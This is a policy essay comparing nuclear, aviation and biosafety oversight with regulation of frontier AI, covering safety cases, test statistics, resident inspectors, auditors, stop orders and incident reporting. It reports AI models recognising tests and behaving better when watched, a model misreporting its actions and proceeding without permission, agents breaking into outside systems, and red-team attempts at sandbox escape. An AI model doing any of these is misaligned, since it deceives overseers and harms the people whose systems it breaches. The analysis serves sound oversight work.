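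In 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Its report, published in September 1978, supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Rasmussen's team had put the error in its probabilities at about a factor of five either way, but the reviewers could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. They criticised the thin data, the statistics and the treatment of shared faults, and found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could not check them properly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

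The accident at Three Mile Island came about ten weeks later. The study had found that small leaks, routine breakdowns and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, which is in effect a small leak, and the operators made it worse. Rasmussen's team had not predicted the accident itself. The Surry reactors they studied were made by Westinghouse, whereas the one at Three Mile Island was a Babcock & Wilcox design whose relief valve tended to open more often. Still, anyone who had used the study to decide what to fix first would have focused on the right kinds of failure.

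A risk assessment can rank dangers usefully even if its estimate of the total risk is unreliable. The total leaves out every accident nobody thought of, but the ranking can still be right despite large errors if they affect most of the dangers in the same way. An AI company might misjudge its overall risk by a factor of 100 and still learn that a stolen password is more likely to lead to disaster than a model escaping its sandbox. Regulators should therefore ask for the calculation, but be slow to grant permission based on the total.

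### How little a clean test proves

A company might prefer to skip such calculations and simply test the finished system many times. Suppose it passes *n* independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

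After 10,000 clean runs of an AI model, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than 3 times in 10,000. If people then use it a billion times, the results still allow

1,000,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 300,000 failures

The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but 10,000 runs cannot show that. Bringing the limit down to one failure in a billion would take three billion clean runs. Whether this matters depends on the kind of failure. A company could tolerate 300,000 rude answers, but not 300,000 working sets of instructions for growing a dangerous virus.

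Aircraft manufacturers face the same statistical problem. To prove through flight alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without one, or about 340,000 years in the air. Manufacturers test parts instead. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. About 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, spread over many pumps, would support the failure rate for each pump. This makes the testing manageable, but the engineers also have to argue that the pumps fail independently.

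That approach does not work well for software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. The FAA expects a more rigorous development process where a software failure would be worse, rather than asking manufacturers for the probability of an error. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the aviation software standard, DO-178C, requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life. An auditor can follow a requirement to the code that carries it out and then to the tests that check the code. Nobody writes an AI model's weights from a list of requirements, so an auditor cannot trace them in the same way.

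The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to 10,000. Attackers search for a request that works, then repeat and share it, so their requests are not a random sample.

### Safety cases for AI training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The risk assessment Belfield suggested for frontier training runs could be a structured safety case, with comments from outside assessors. Mark and Scher would also want developers to make the case for a release before development begins. But a case written that early would concern a model that nobody can yet test.

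OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal of 28 September 2026, partly avoids this difficulty. It argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model attempts tasks and adjusts to the scores it gets. By that stage a model exists, and the developer can test saved copies as training proceeds. OpenAI had already done something similar in August, when it held back its largest planned run while it trained smaller models and collected more evidence about their behaviour. It restarted the run on 28 August.

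The documents would cover how the company trains the model to follow its developers' intentions, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team would then look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, and the training team would have to reply. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, adds that the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader would each be able to veto the run. OpenAI would also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later found a problem that undermined the case, such as a new security hole. A written dissent might well have exposed the weakness of the Nimrod case, though at OpenAI the dissenters and the people with a veto would all be employees.

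The guidelines also had a large gap. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases alongside its reviews at each stage, so its practice may now be broader.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries in particular that lists of known risks leave out those nobody has imagined. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an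 AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, expect that it will be hard for traditional safety cases to provide the certainty the nuclear industry requires when AI is used inside its plants.

If a developer concedes that its safety case is not rigorous, a regulator applying the reactor rule strictly would refuse permission. Developers can fairly object that this would amount to a ban. A regulator could instead demand wide safety margins, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with early reactors. It could accept a weaker safety case for a model with very little access and require a stronger one as the developer gives the model more.

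Companies will also want to reuse one model's safety case for the next. The NRC allowed a similar kind of reuse in October 2026, when it let applicants for commercial licences use test data from government demonstration reactors. Critics feared this would bypass independent review, and the agency replied that it would still evaluate every application itself, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Reuse is reasonable if the commercial reactor has the same design as the demonstration reactor. But a new AI model has different weights and may behave differently even if the company trained it in much the same way. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests of how well a model does what people want, so a safety case that relied on the older model's results would have been wrong.

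### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and to clean the exhaust fully only during the test. The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers found the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

With AI, nobody has to write such a program. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and developers then reward them for good behaviour in artificial situations. A model may learn to tell these situations from real ones by their generic names, overly tidy files or obvious temptations. Test results are weaker evidence of safety whenever the model behaves differently in the two settings, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

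The 3/*n* rule gives an idea of how much weaker the evidence is when a model can recognise tests. Suppose that a model recognises 8,000 of 10,000 clean runs as tests, and that it always behaves well when it does. Only the other 2,000 runs show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The upper limit on its failure rate in that situation rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 2,000, which allows 1.5 million failures in a billion uses. If the model recognises every run, the tests set no limit. The tester usually doesn't know what share of runs the model recognised, since it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

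A failed test is good evidence even if the model knew it was being tested, because a model that misbehaves during a test is unlikely to do better elsewhere. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported its own actions and went ahead without permission during OpenAI's tests. OpenAI cancelled the release, and did not need to know whether the model had recognised the tests to make that decision.

OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block a run. This is sensible, but it gives a team with a deadline a reason to train away the visible signs of recognition, which might leave the recognition itself intact. The guidelines would partly guard against this by keeping automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its thinking.

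Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real tasks that staff have given it. They can also monitor the model in real use, much as the researchers measured Volkswagen's cars on the road, but then they learn of a failure only when it happens. OpenAI has built classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it processes each piece of text, according to Help Net Security. These don't rely on the model's account of what it is doing, but nobody has shown that they would catch every dangerous plan.

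The most promising substitute is for a developer to assume that the model will try to escape and then show that it would fail, much as a reactor applicant must assume a release from the core. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents that are supposed to be isolated. This test can work even if the contained model behaves badly, but only if the attacking models try as hard as they can and are about as capable as the model the sandbox has to hold. The second condition is difficult to meet when the company is about to train a model more capable than any it has.

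Such evidence can support permission to train a model or test it in isolation. It counts for much less at release, when customers connect the model to their own files, software and networks. A regulator would then have to rely more on behavioural tests and records of monitored use, which are weaker evidence. The regulator would therefore do better to allow release in steps, starting with a few users and limited access, and to ask for a new safety case before each expansion.

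## Deciding who does the checking

Someone has to review a safety case critically, and most of the people who could do this for a frontier model work for AI companies. A legislature can hire its own inspectors, let company employees act for the regulator, have competitors review one another or rely on private auditors. Company employees know the system best but have the most to lose by finding fault with it, while outsiders can speak more freely but may not know which parts of the system to examine.

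### Inspectors who live near the plant

The NRC keeps at least two of its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014) traces these resident inspectors to a trial programme in 1974. Twenty were at work by 1978, and after Three Mile Island the NRC expanded the programme to every operating site by 1981. According to the NRC, the inspectors visit control rooms, read logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and talk to employees about safety concerns.

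The rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the plant to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they meet the identification, security and radiation requirements. The plant must also give them a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

Resident inspectors report to managers in an NRC regional office and talk with them several times a week. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* tells those managers to check that inspectors verify the company's information independently. Managers also ask the company for feedback, because the agency wants inspectors to be free of hostility as well as favouritism. The company can use this to complain about a strict inspector, but managers must establish whether the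 complaint is valid. The inspectors' findings go into public quarterly reports, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

An inspector who lives in a small town for years may become friends with the people who run the plant. The NRC therefore discourages inspectors from socialising with plant employees, makes them spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and limits how long they can stay. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, argued that the seven-year limit made the posts hard to fill. In September 2025 the commission raised it to ten years (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Inspectors also shouldn't be moved too quickly, since a newcomer needs time to learn the plant. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2025) refers to a minimum stay of four years.

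Even resident inspectors can miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining about a centimetre thick still held the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had let the plant postpone an inspection largely to spare its owner the expense.

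An NRC employee told Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, that inspectors find things companies overlook. According to the NRC, the current inspection system required about 2,165 hours per site each year when it began in 2000, or roughly one person's working year. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that changes approved or proposed by March 2026 would cut the routine hours by 38 percent while keeping two resident inspectors at each plant. Officials justify the cut partly by noting that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning found few problems. But plants may have few problems in these areas because someone inspects them, and the number of findings can't show whether that is so.

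### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do part of its checking. It used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. In 2005 it introduced a system that authorises companies instead, and each company selects and manages the employees who act for the agency. During the certification of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's authorised unit, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

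By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. A certification plan describes how the manufacturer will show that a part of the design meets the rules. The delegated work came to include the flight-control software MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

MCAS originally acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It switched on only when the plane both met the airflow at a steep angle and was under strong g-forces, and it could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In early 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds. The new version could move the tail by 2.5 degrees, and one faulty sensor could set it off.

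FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not, because Boeing had not sent them documents describing it. The FAA group that decides what pilots must learn did not know either. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked this group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots with fraud, but a jury acquitted him.

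Boeing also knew that pilots might take longer to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation than the roughly four seconds it assumed. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee's 2020 report found that four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this test, and found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who acted for the FAA reported possible undue pressure and 29 percent feared the consequences of reporting it.

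Delegation was only part of the problem. An FAA engineer who personally checked the original safety assessment would still have approved a much weaker system than the one Boeing put into service. Any reviewer, public or private, needs to hear about changes made after the review.

After the two crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how it might fail. Before the FAA delegates work on a new critical feature, it must review the assumptions about how pilots will behave. It must also approve each new member of a manufacturer's delegated unit and assign each one an FAA adviser. Managers who interfere with the unit's work face penalties.

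The law kept delegation, and some of the pressure remained. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish people through their pay or layoff rankings. By then the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of this work, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

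Nuclear regulators are starting to delegate more as well. The NRC has run mock attacks on power plants since 1991 to test their guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that after 2028 the companies operating the plants will run these exercises while the NRC observes. The agency will still choose the target. An official argued that the companies' knowledge of their own sites would make the attacks more realistic. That may be true, but a company has little reason to plan an attack that would embarrass it. AI developers that test their safeguards with attacks by their own teams have the same conflict of interest.

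### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

Reactor operators set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. Public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to Live Science.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of some 20 people to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes specialists on loan from other operators, watches the staff at work and looks for bad habits as well as broken rules. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives, so a manager with a poor rating has to face colleagues who know about it. A poor rating can also raise the plant's insurance premiums, because the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership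 and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

Confidentiality encourages employees to be frank, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether INPO is strict enough. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from a consumer group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them.

INPO cannot close a plant, and its peer pressure on Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania worked much better once the regulator, the NRC, had stopped the reactors. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly attacked the company's leadership, and the two top executives left early the next year.

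In a September 2026 Los Angeles Times article, David Victor proposes that the large AI companies working in the United States build a similar organisation and expand it later. He wants it to concentrate on learning about new risks, which he distinguishes from enforcing binding rules. He discloses that he sits on INPO's advisory board, which may have influenced his praise of the institute.

Victor admits the proposal's main weakness, which is that he doubts Washington can still credibly threaten to regulate. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he uses the electric utilities to show why that threat matters. After a huge blackout in the north-eastern United States, they set up a reliability organisation because they feared inflexible rules. Its standards were voluntary, but after another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in 2003, Congress provided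 for mandatory standards in 2005. Fear of regulation had led the utilities to create the organisation, but had not made every member follow its standards.

Victor also acknowledges that nuclear power offers lessons mainly about operating a technology, whereas some AI risks come from inventing it. INPO's visitors knew what a well-run control room looked like, but nobody has yet run a company with superhuman AI systems. Commercial rivalry is another obstacle. In 1979 most American utilities had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another how they worked. An OpenAI engineer reviewing an unreleased Google model would learn commercially valuable information. Elon Musk has also suggested peer review before advanced models are released, but the companies have yet to solve the problem of revealing such information to competitors.

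Biosafety committees are a weaker form of peer review because most members work at the same institution as the scientist whose plan they are judging. These colleagues know the laboratory and can ask detailed questions, but they may need the scientist's vote or support later, and the university wants the grant. The two outside members help only if they attend and understand the work.

A case at Texas A&M University shows how little the public may learn from local oversight. In 2006 a laboratory worker at the university caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, and the university broke the law by not reporting it to the government. An activist group discovered the case the following year by requesting university records. The CDC then suspended the university's research on dangerous pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. Since June 2025 the NIH has required institutions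 to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees, which at least lets outsiders see what a committee discussed.

### Auditors and the people who pay them

Private auditors can be more independent than a company's employees, but that depends heavily on who hires them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, compared this arrangement with a reformed one in several hundred factories.

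Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. They later added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

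The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each helped. Particles are also much easier to measure than an AI model's tendency to deceive people. But the false reports did not come from a lack of expertise, and the reform worked without moving the audits to a government department. This is good evidence that an AI company should not choose and pay its own auditor.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Independence | Access | Cost |
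|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | Good if the agency can recruit and train | High, unless officials are too close to the industry or under political pressure | Broad, with legal backing | High, though fees can cover it |
| Company staff acting for the regulator | Highest on the company's own design | Low without protection from managers | Very broad, but managers may not pass on what staff learn | Low for the government |
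| Industry peer review | High, with experience from other companies | Moderate; members share an interest in the industry's reputation | Broad if members trust one another | Moderate; members lend their experts |
| Private auditors | Varies; they can pay market salaries | Low if the company chooses them, much higher if someone else does | Whatever the law or contract provides | Moderate; usually the company pays |

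### Who could check an AI company

Embedded evaluators are the closest AI equivalent of resident inspectors. These outside examiners work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei asked for them in September 2026. Because they work on site, they can see things that a test of the finished model would miss, such as abandoned experiments, warnings from staff and how a team reacts when a monitor raises an alarm.

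Victor thinks Amodei's version lacks the necessary independence. The rules for resident inspectors show how to fix this. A public body would choose the evaluators and receive their reports. The company could not remove the evaluators, and its staff could speak to them in private. The evaluators would need a legal right of access to training data, logs, internal test results and unreleased models, because under a voluntary contract a company could narrow that access after an unwelcome report or let the contract expire.

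Some of the NRC's methods would need to change for AI. A resident inspector can walk through a plant and notice a leak, but an AI company's work happens in code and in millions of agent logs. Evaluators would therefore need their own software for searching the logs, and permission to run it without telling the team they were examining. The NRC also tells resident inspectors not to track minor issues, so that they focus on the most important ones. AI evaluators should track minor issues, because nobody yet knows which small oddities in a model's behaviour precede a serious failure.

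Independent verification organisations would be private bodies that check AI companies under government supervision. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield described a version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy the services of one. These regulators could pay market salaries and develop new tests faster than a government agency. But if AI companies can choose their regulator, the most lenient one will attract the most customers unless the government catches it. To prevent this, the government could assign the regulators, pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their tests, as in the Gujarat reforms.

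The government testing centres, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and can keep their tests secret from developers. In 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They have gained access to unreleased models through agreements with developers, and can learn little from a few weeks of tests about how a company runs a model internally. They would be most useful for checking other evaluators' results and for running tests that private bodies should not, such as those involving details of biological weapons.

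AI companies' own staff will have to do some of the checking, because only they can run thousands of tests on each saved copy of a model during training. But the 2020 aviation law suggests some minimum conditions, including protection from retaliation, direct contact with the regulator and a duty to report changes. An AI company would repeat the MCAS problem if it tested a model with limited tools, got approval, and then gave the model access to the whole internal network without telling anyone.

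### Capture and the shortage of experts

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which people now call regulatory capture. In debates about AI rules, the term covers both Sacks's objection about fixed costs and a separate complaint that the regulator will be too gentle with the largest companies. Both problems can occur at once if a lengthy approval process keeps newcomers out while officials trust the established firms to do most of the checking themselves.

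Davis-Besse and the collusion before Fukushima are strong evidence for the second complaint. Allison MacFarlane, a former head of the NRC, told Nilsen that the collusion included "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems. Sacks's complaint about costs is a reason to exempt small developers whose models are far from the frontier, but a poor reason to exempt the largest developers.

A regulator without experts is also easy to capture, because its staff have to accept the company's explanations. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 employees in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement. In 2024 Congress had given the NRC new powers to hire quickly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used them only to pay 18 employees bonuses totaling $335,000. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell complained that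 interns and fellows would replace the most experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

Recruiting would be even harder for an AI regulator, since most federal pay scales stop at about $200,000 a year and AI companies pay senior researchers far more. Good recruits can also end up in the wrong job. Lochbaum, who once taught NRC inspectors, recalls that one student had 30 years' experience with one reactor type but that the agency was training them for another.

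But frontier AI has far fewer sites to inspect than nuclear power, for which the NRC has about 150 resident inspectors. Placing twenty evaluators at each of five AI companies would take 100 people. Even if each cost $1 million a year, including salary, computing and support, the total would be $100 million, about an eighth of one percent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. Fees could cover this without letting companies choose their examiners. In 2012 the NRC recovered 90 percent of its budget from the companies it licensed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

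The shortage is therefore a good reason to pay evaluators well and borrow specialists from universities and private firms, but not to leave the final judgement with the companies. A small public agency could choose and direct the evaluators, while company staff ran routine tests and an industry body shared lessons between firms. Evaluators would have to sell any shares in AI companies and wait before joining a company they had examined. These conditions would deter some of the best candidates, since many people who understand frontier models own shares from a previous job.

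Rotating evaluators between companies could also expose trade secrets. An NRC inspector who spends a week at another plant carries few valuable secrets there, but an evaluator who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would know about OpenAI's unreleased methods. Companies will object, with some justification. One answer is to make the evaluators federal employees, because federal law already makes it a crime for them to disclose a company's trade secrets without authorisation.

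## Preparing to stop, report and compensate

If an evaluator inside an AI company finds that a model already in use is dangerous, the finding will do little good unless someone can order the company to stop, officials hear about the danger in time, and there is money to compensate anyone the model has harmed. Nobody can arrange all of this during an emergency. Nuclear operators follow rules for stopping, reporting and compensating, some with deadlines set in hours. Aviation regulators had the power to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash but waited until the second, which was too late. AI companies in 2026 mostly improvised.

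### Limits that shut a reactor down

Every US reactor licence includes technical specifications, the conditions under which the plant may run. Engineers take the numerical limits from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from an NRC training manual, the analysis assumes a maximum cooling-water pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the licence sets the limit at 1,325. If the reactor exceeds any safety limit, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the operator to shut it down and not restart it until the NRC agrees.

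Lesser problems come with a repair deadline. If one of two emergency diesel generators breaks down, for instance, the operators typically have 72 hours to fix it. If they fail, they must take the reactor out of operation within the next six hours. Nobody has to show that an accident is likely, and the plant manager cannot keep the reactor running on the grounds that customers need the electricity. In the most urgent cases, sensors trigger the control rods without waiting for a human decision, and the reaction stops within seconds.

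The rules let operators depart from a licence condition only in an emergency, when they see no other way to protect the public. A senior operator must approve the departure, and the licensee must tell the NRC within an hour.

Automatic limits also stop reactors that are operating safely. In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down unexpectedly several times a year. Now it does so less than once a year, largely because operators found and fixed the causes of false alarms.

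### Fifteen more crashes

There is no comparable rule for grounding airliners. FAA officials decide case by case, and their decision about the 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. In December its engineers estimated that unless Boeing also fixed the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even assuming that 99 crews in 100 responded correctly to a failure. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators did so the day after. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, saying that new satellite data had linked the two accidents.

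Fifteen crashes sounds like an obvious reason to stop, but the officials could have looked at the figure differently. It covered an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and only about 350 were flying. If each of the 4,800 flew for 30 years, the estimate works out at

15 / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 1 crash per 9,600 aircraft-years

At that rate, 350 aircraft had about a 1.5 percent chance of a crash in five months. An official who expected new software soon could have considered that risk tolerable.

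The estimated risk also exceeded the limit in the FAA's design standard. At 3,000 flight hours a year, one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years is one per 29 million hours, about 35 times the permitted rate for a catastrophic failure. If that limit had applied automatically to aircraft in service, the FAA would have grounded the fleet in December. But under an automatic rule, one pessimistic assumption in an estimate could ground a safe aircraft. A reasonable rule would require officials to ground a fleet when the estimate exceeds the limit, unless they publish their reasons for letting it fly.

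### Stopping a model that runs in many places

An airline knows where its aircraft are, and none of them can take off without a crew. A frontier model may be running as thousands of copies, some on the developer's computers and some on those of cloud companies that resell it. Customers may have agents halfway through long tasks, holding passwords to other systems. A stop order, meaning a binding instruction to suspend an activity already under way, would have to state which of these must stop:

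- Training and testing.
- Use by the company's own staff and agents.
- Use by customers, including through other companies' clouds.
- The agents' passwords and network connections, which may go on working after the model stops.

The order should also require the company to preserve and secure the weights and logs, since deleting a model would destroy the evidence investigators need.

Stopping every use of the model at once could itself hurt people if a hospital or a power company relied on it. The developer should therefore keep an older, approved model ready to take over, and rehearse the switch to learn whether it takes minutes or days.

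Some AI stops could be automatic. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, but the company didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so no official could have ordered a stop in time. A system that cut off the test as soon as an agent connected to the outside might have stopped the attack in time, and a second system could halt agents whenever their monitoring failed. Neither would require anyone to judge how dangerous the model is. Both depend on watching every route out, which is difficult when the agents are good at finding new ones.

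Once a developer has published a model's weights, officials can order the developer, the download sites and the large cloud companies to stop supplying the model, but they cannot reach private copies. The response then has to shift towards protecting likely targets. Some of the bills proposed this year would create shutdown powers, and they need to account for private copies that a shutdown order cannot reach.

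### Hours for reactors, days for AI

Officials can only stop something they know about. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives plants one, four or eight hours to telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), depending on the event. The NRC wants the calls so it can act if the public is in danger and answer questions if people are worried.

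The eight-hour category includes many near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. A plant has to report a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system that day. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites a 2024 report from the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where part of the containment had not worked for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown. During an event, operators must also report any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", and the same wording would suit an AI law well.

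Broad reporting requirements produce some reports of little value. In the NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2024), agency staff asked to drop some of the non-emergency reporting categories. AI regulators could likewise start with broad requirements and narrow them once they know which reports are useful.

AI rules allow more time, as Zhang and colleagues show in their comparison of California, New York and the European Union.

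| Rule | What the operator, laboratory or developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US reactors | A declared emergency, or an emergency departure from the licence | 1 hour |
| US reactors | The start of a shutdown that the licence requires | 4 hours |
| US reactors | A seriously weakened safety barrier, or a fault that could have disabled a safety function | 8 hours |
| NIH biosafety guidelines | The escape of an engineered organism from containment | 24 hours |
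| California's SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

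Shorter deadlines alone would not have helped much in 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents. If the reporting period started when the developer discovered an incident, it would not have begun by then. California's law also may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. The law defines most critical incidents by death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not if an evaluation was designed to provoke that behaviour.

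Reporting the intrusion into Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme, to the authorities took longer. The intrusion happened in June, OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government received a report in September, at least two months after the intrusion. Going by the months alone, OpenAI could have waited anywhere from a day to about eight weeks after it knew. A reactor operator would have had to report a comparable problem within hours.

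These cases suggest two duties in addition to a deadline. Developers should have to monitor their agents closely enough to notice an intrusion. China's non-binding guidelines for generative AI already recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, according to Zhang and colleagues. Developers should also have to warn the victim and the victim's government, because officials in Canberra will not learn that their systems were breached from a report filed only in California or Brussels.

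### Confessing to a near miss

A pilot who nearly causes a crash may be the only person who knows why. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

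The FAA responded by paying NASA to run a confidential reporting system, which opened in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and hazards. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and issues warnings. The FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days and meet a few other conditions. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

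NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works partly because NASA cannot punish anyone, so people tell it about mistakes they would not admit to the FAA. An AI version would need a similarly neutral host. Anonymity would be harder to protect because only a few companies train frontier models, and a strange incident would often identify the company and perhaps the team. The host might have to withhold details or combine several cases before publishing.

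Confidential reports should supplement compulsory ones. An engineer may reveal that colleagues routinely ignore an alarm, which the company would be unlikely to volunteer. But nobody should be able to keep a break-in at another company confidential by treating it only as something to learn from.

### Ortega's incident regime

The hardest part of a reporting law is defining an incident. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" certain harms. Ortega, who works at Apollo Research, objects that staff on call may not be able to quickly judge whether an event meets this definition. If a model helps someone flood a water-treatment plant's network with traffic, there may be no expert on water systems available to assess how serious the attack is.

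Ortega proposes that the developer write a "national security case" before release. This is a safety case limited to extreme threats such as biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, whether or not it did harm.

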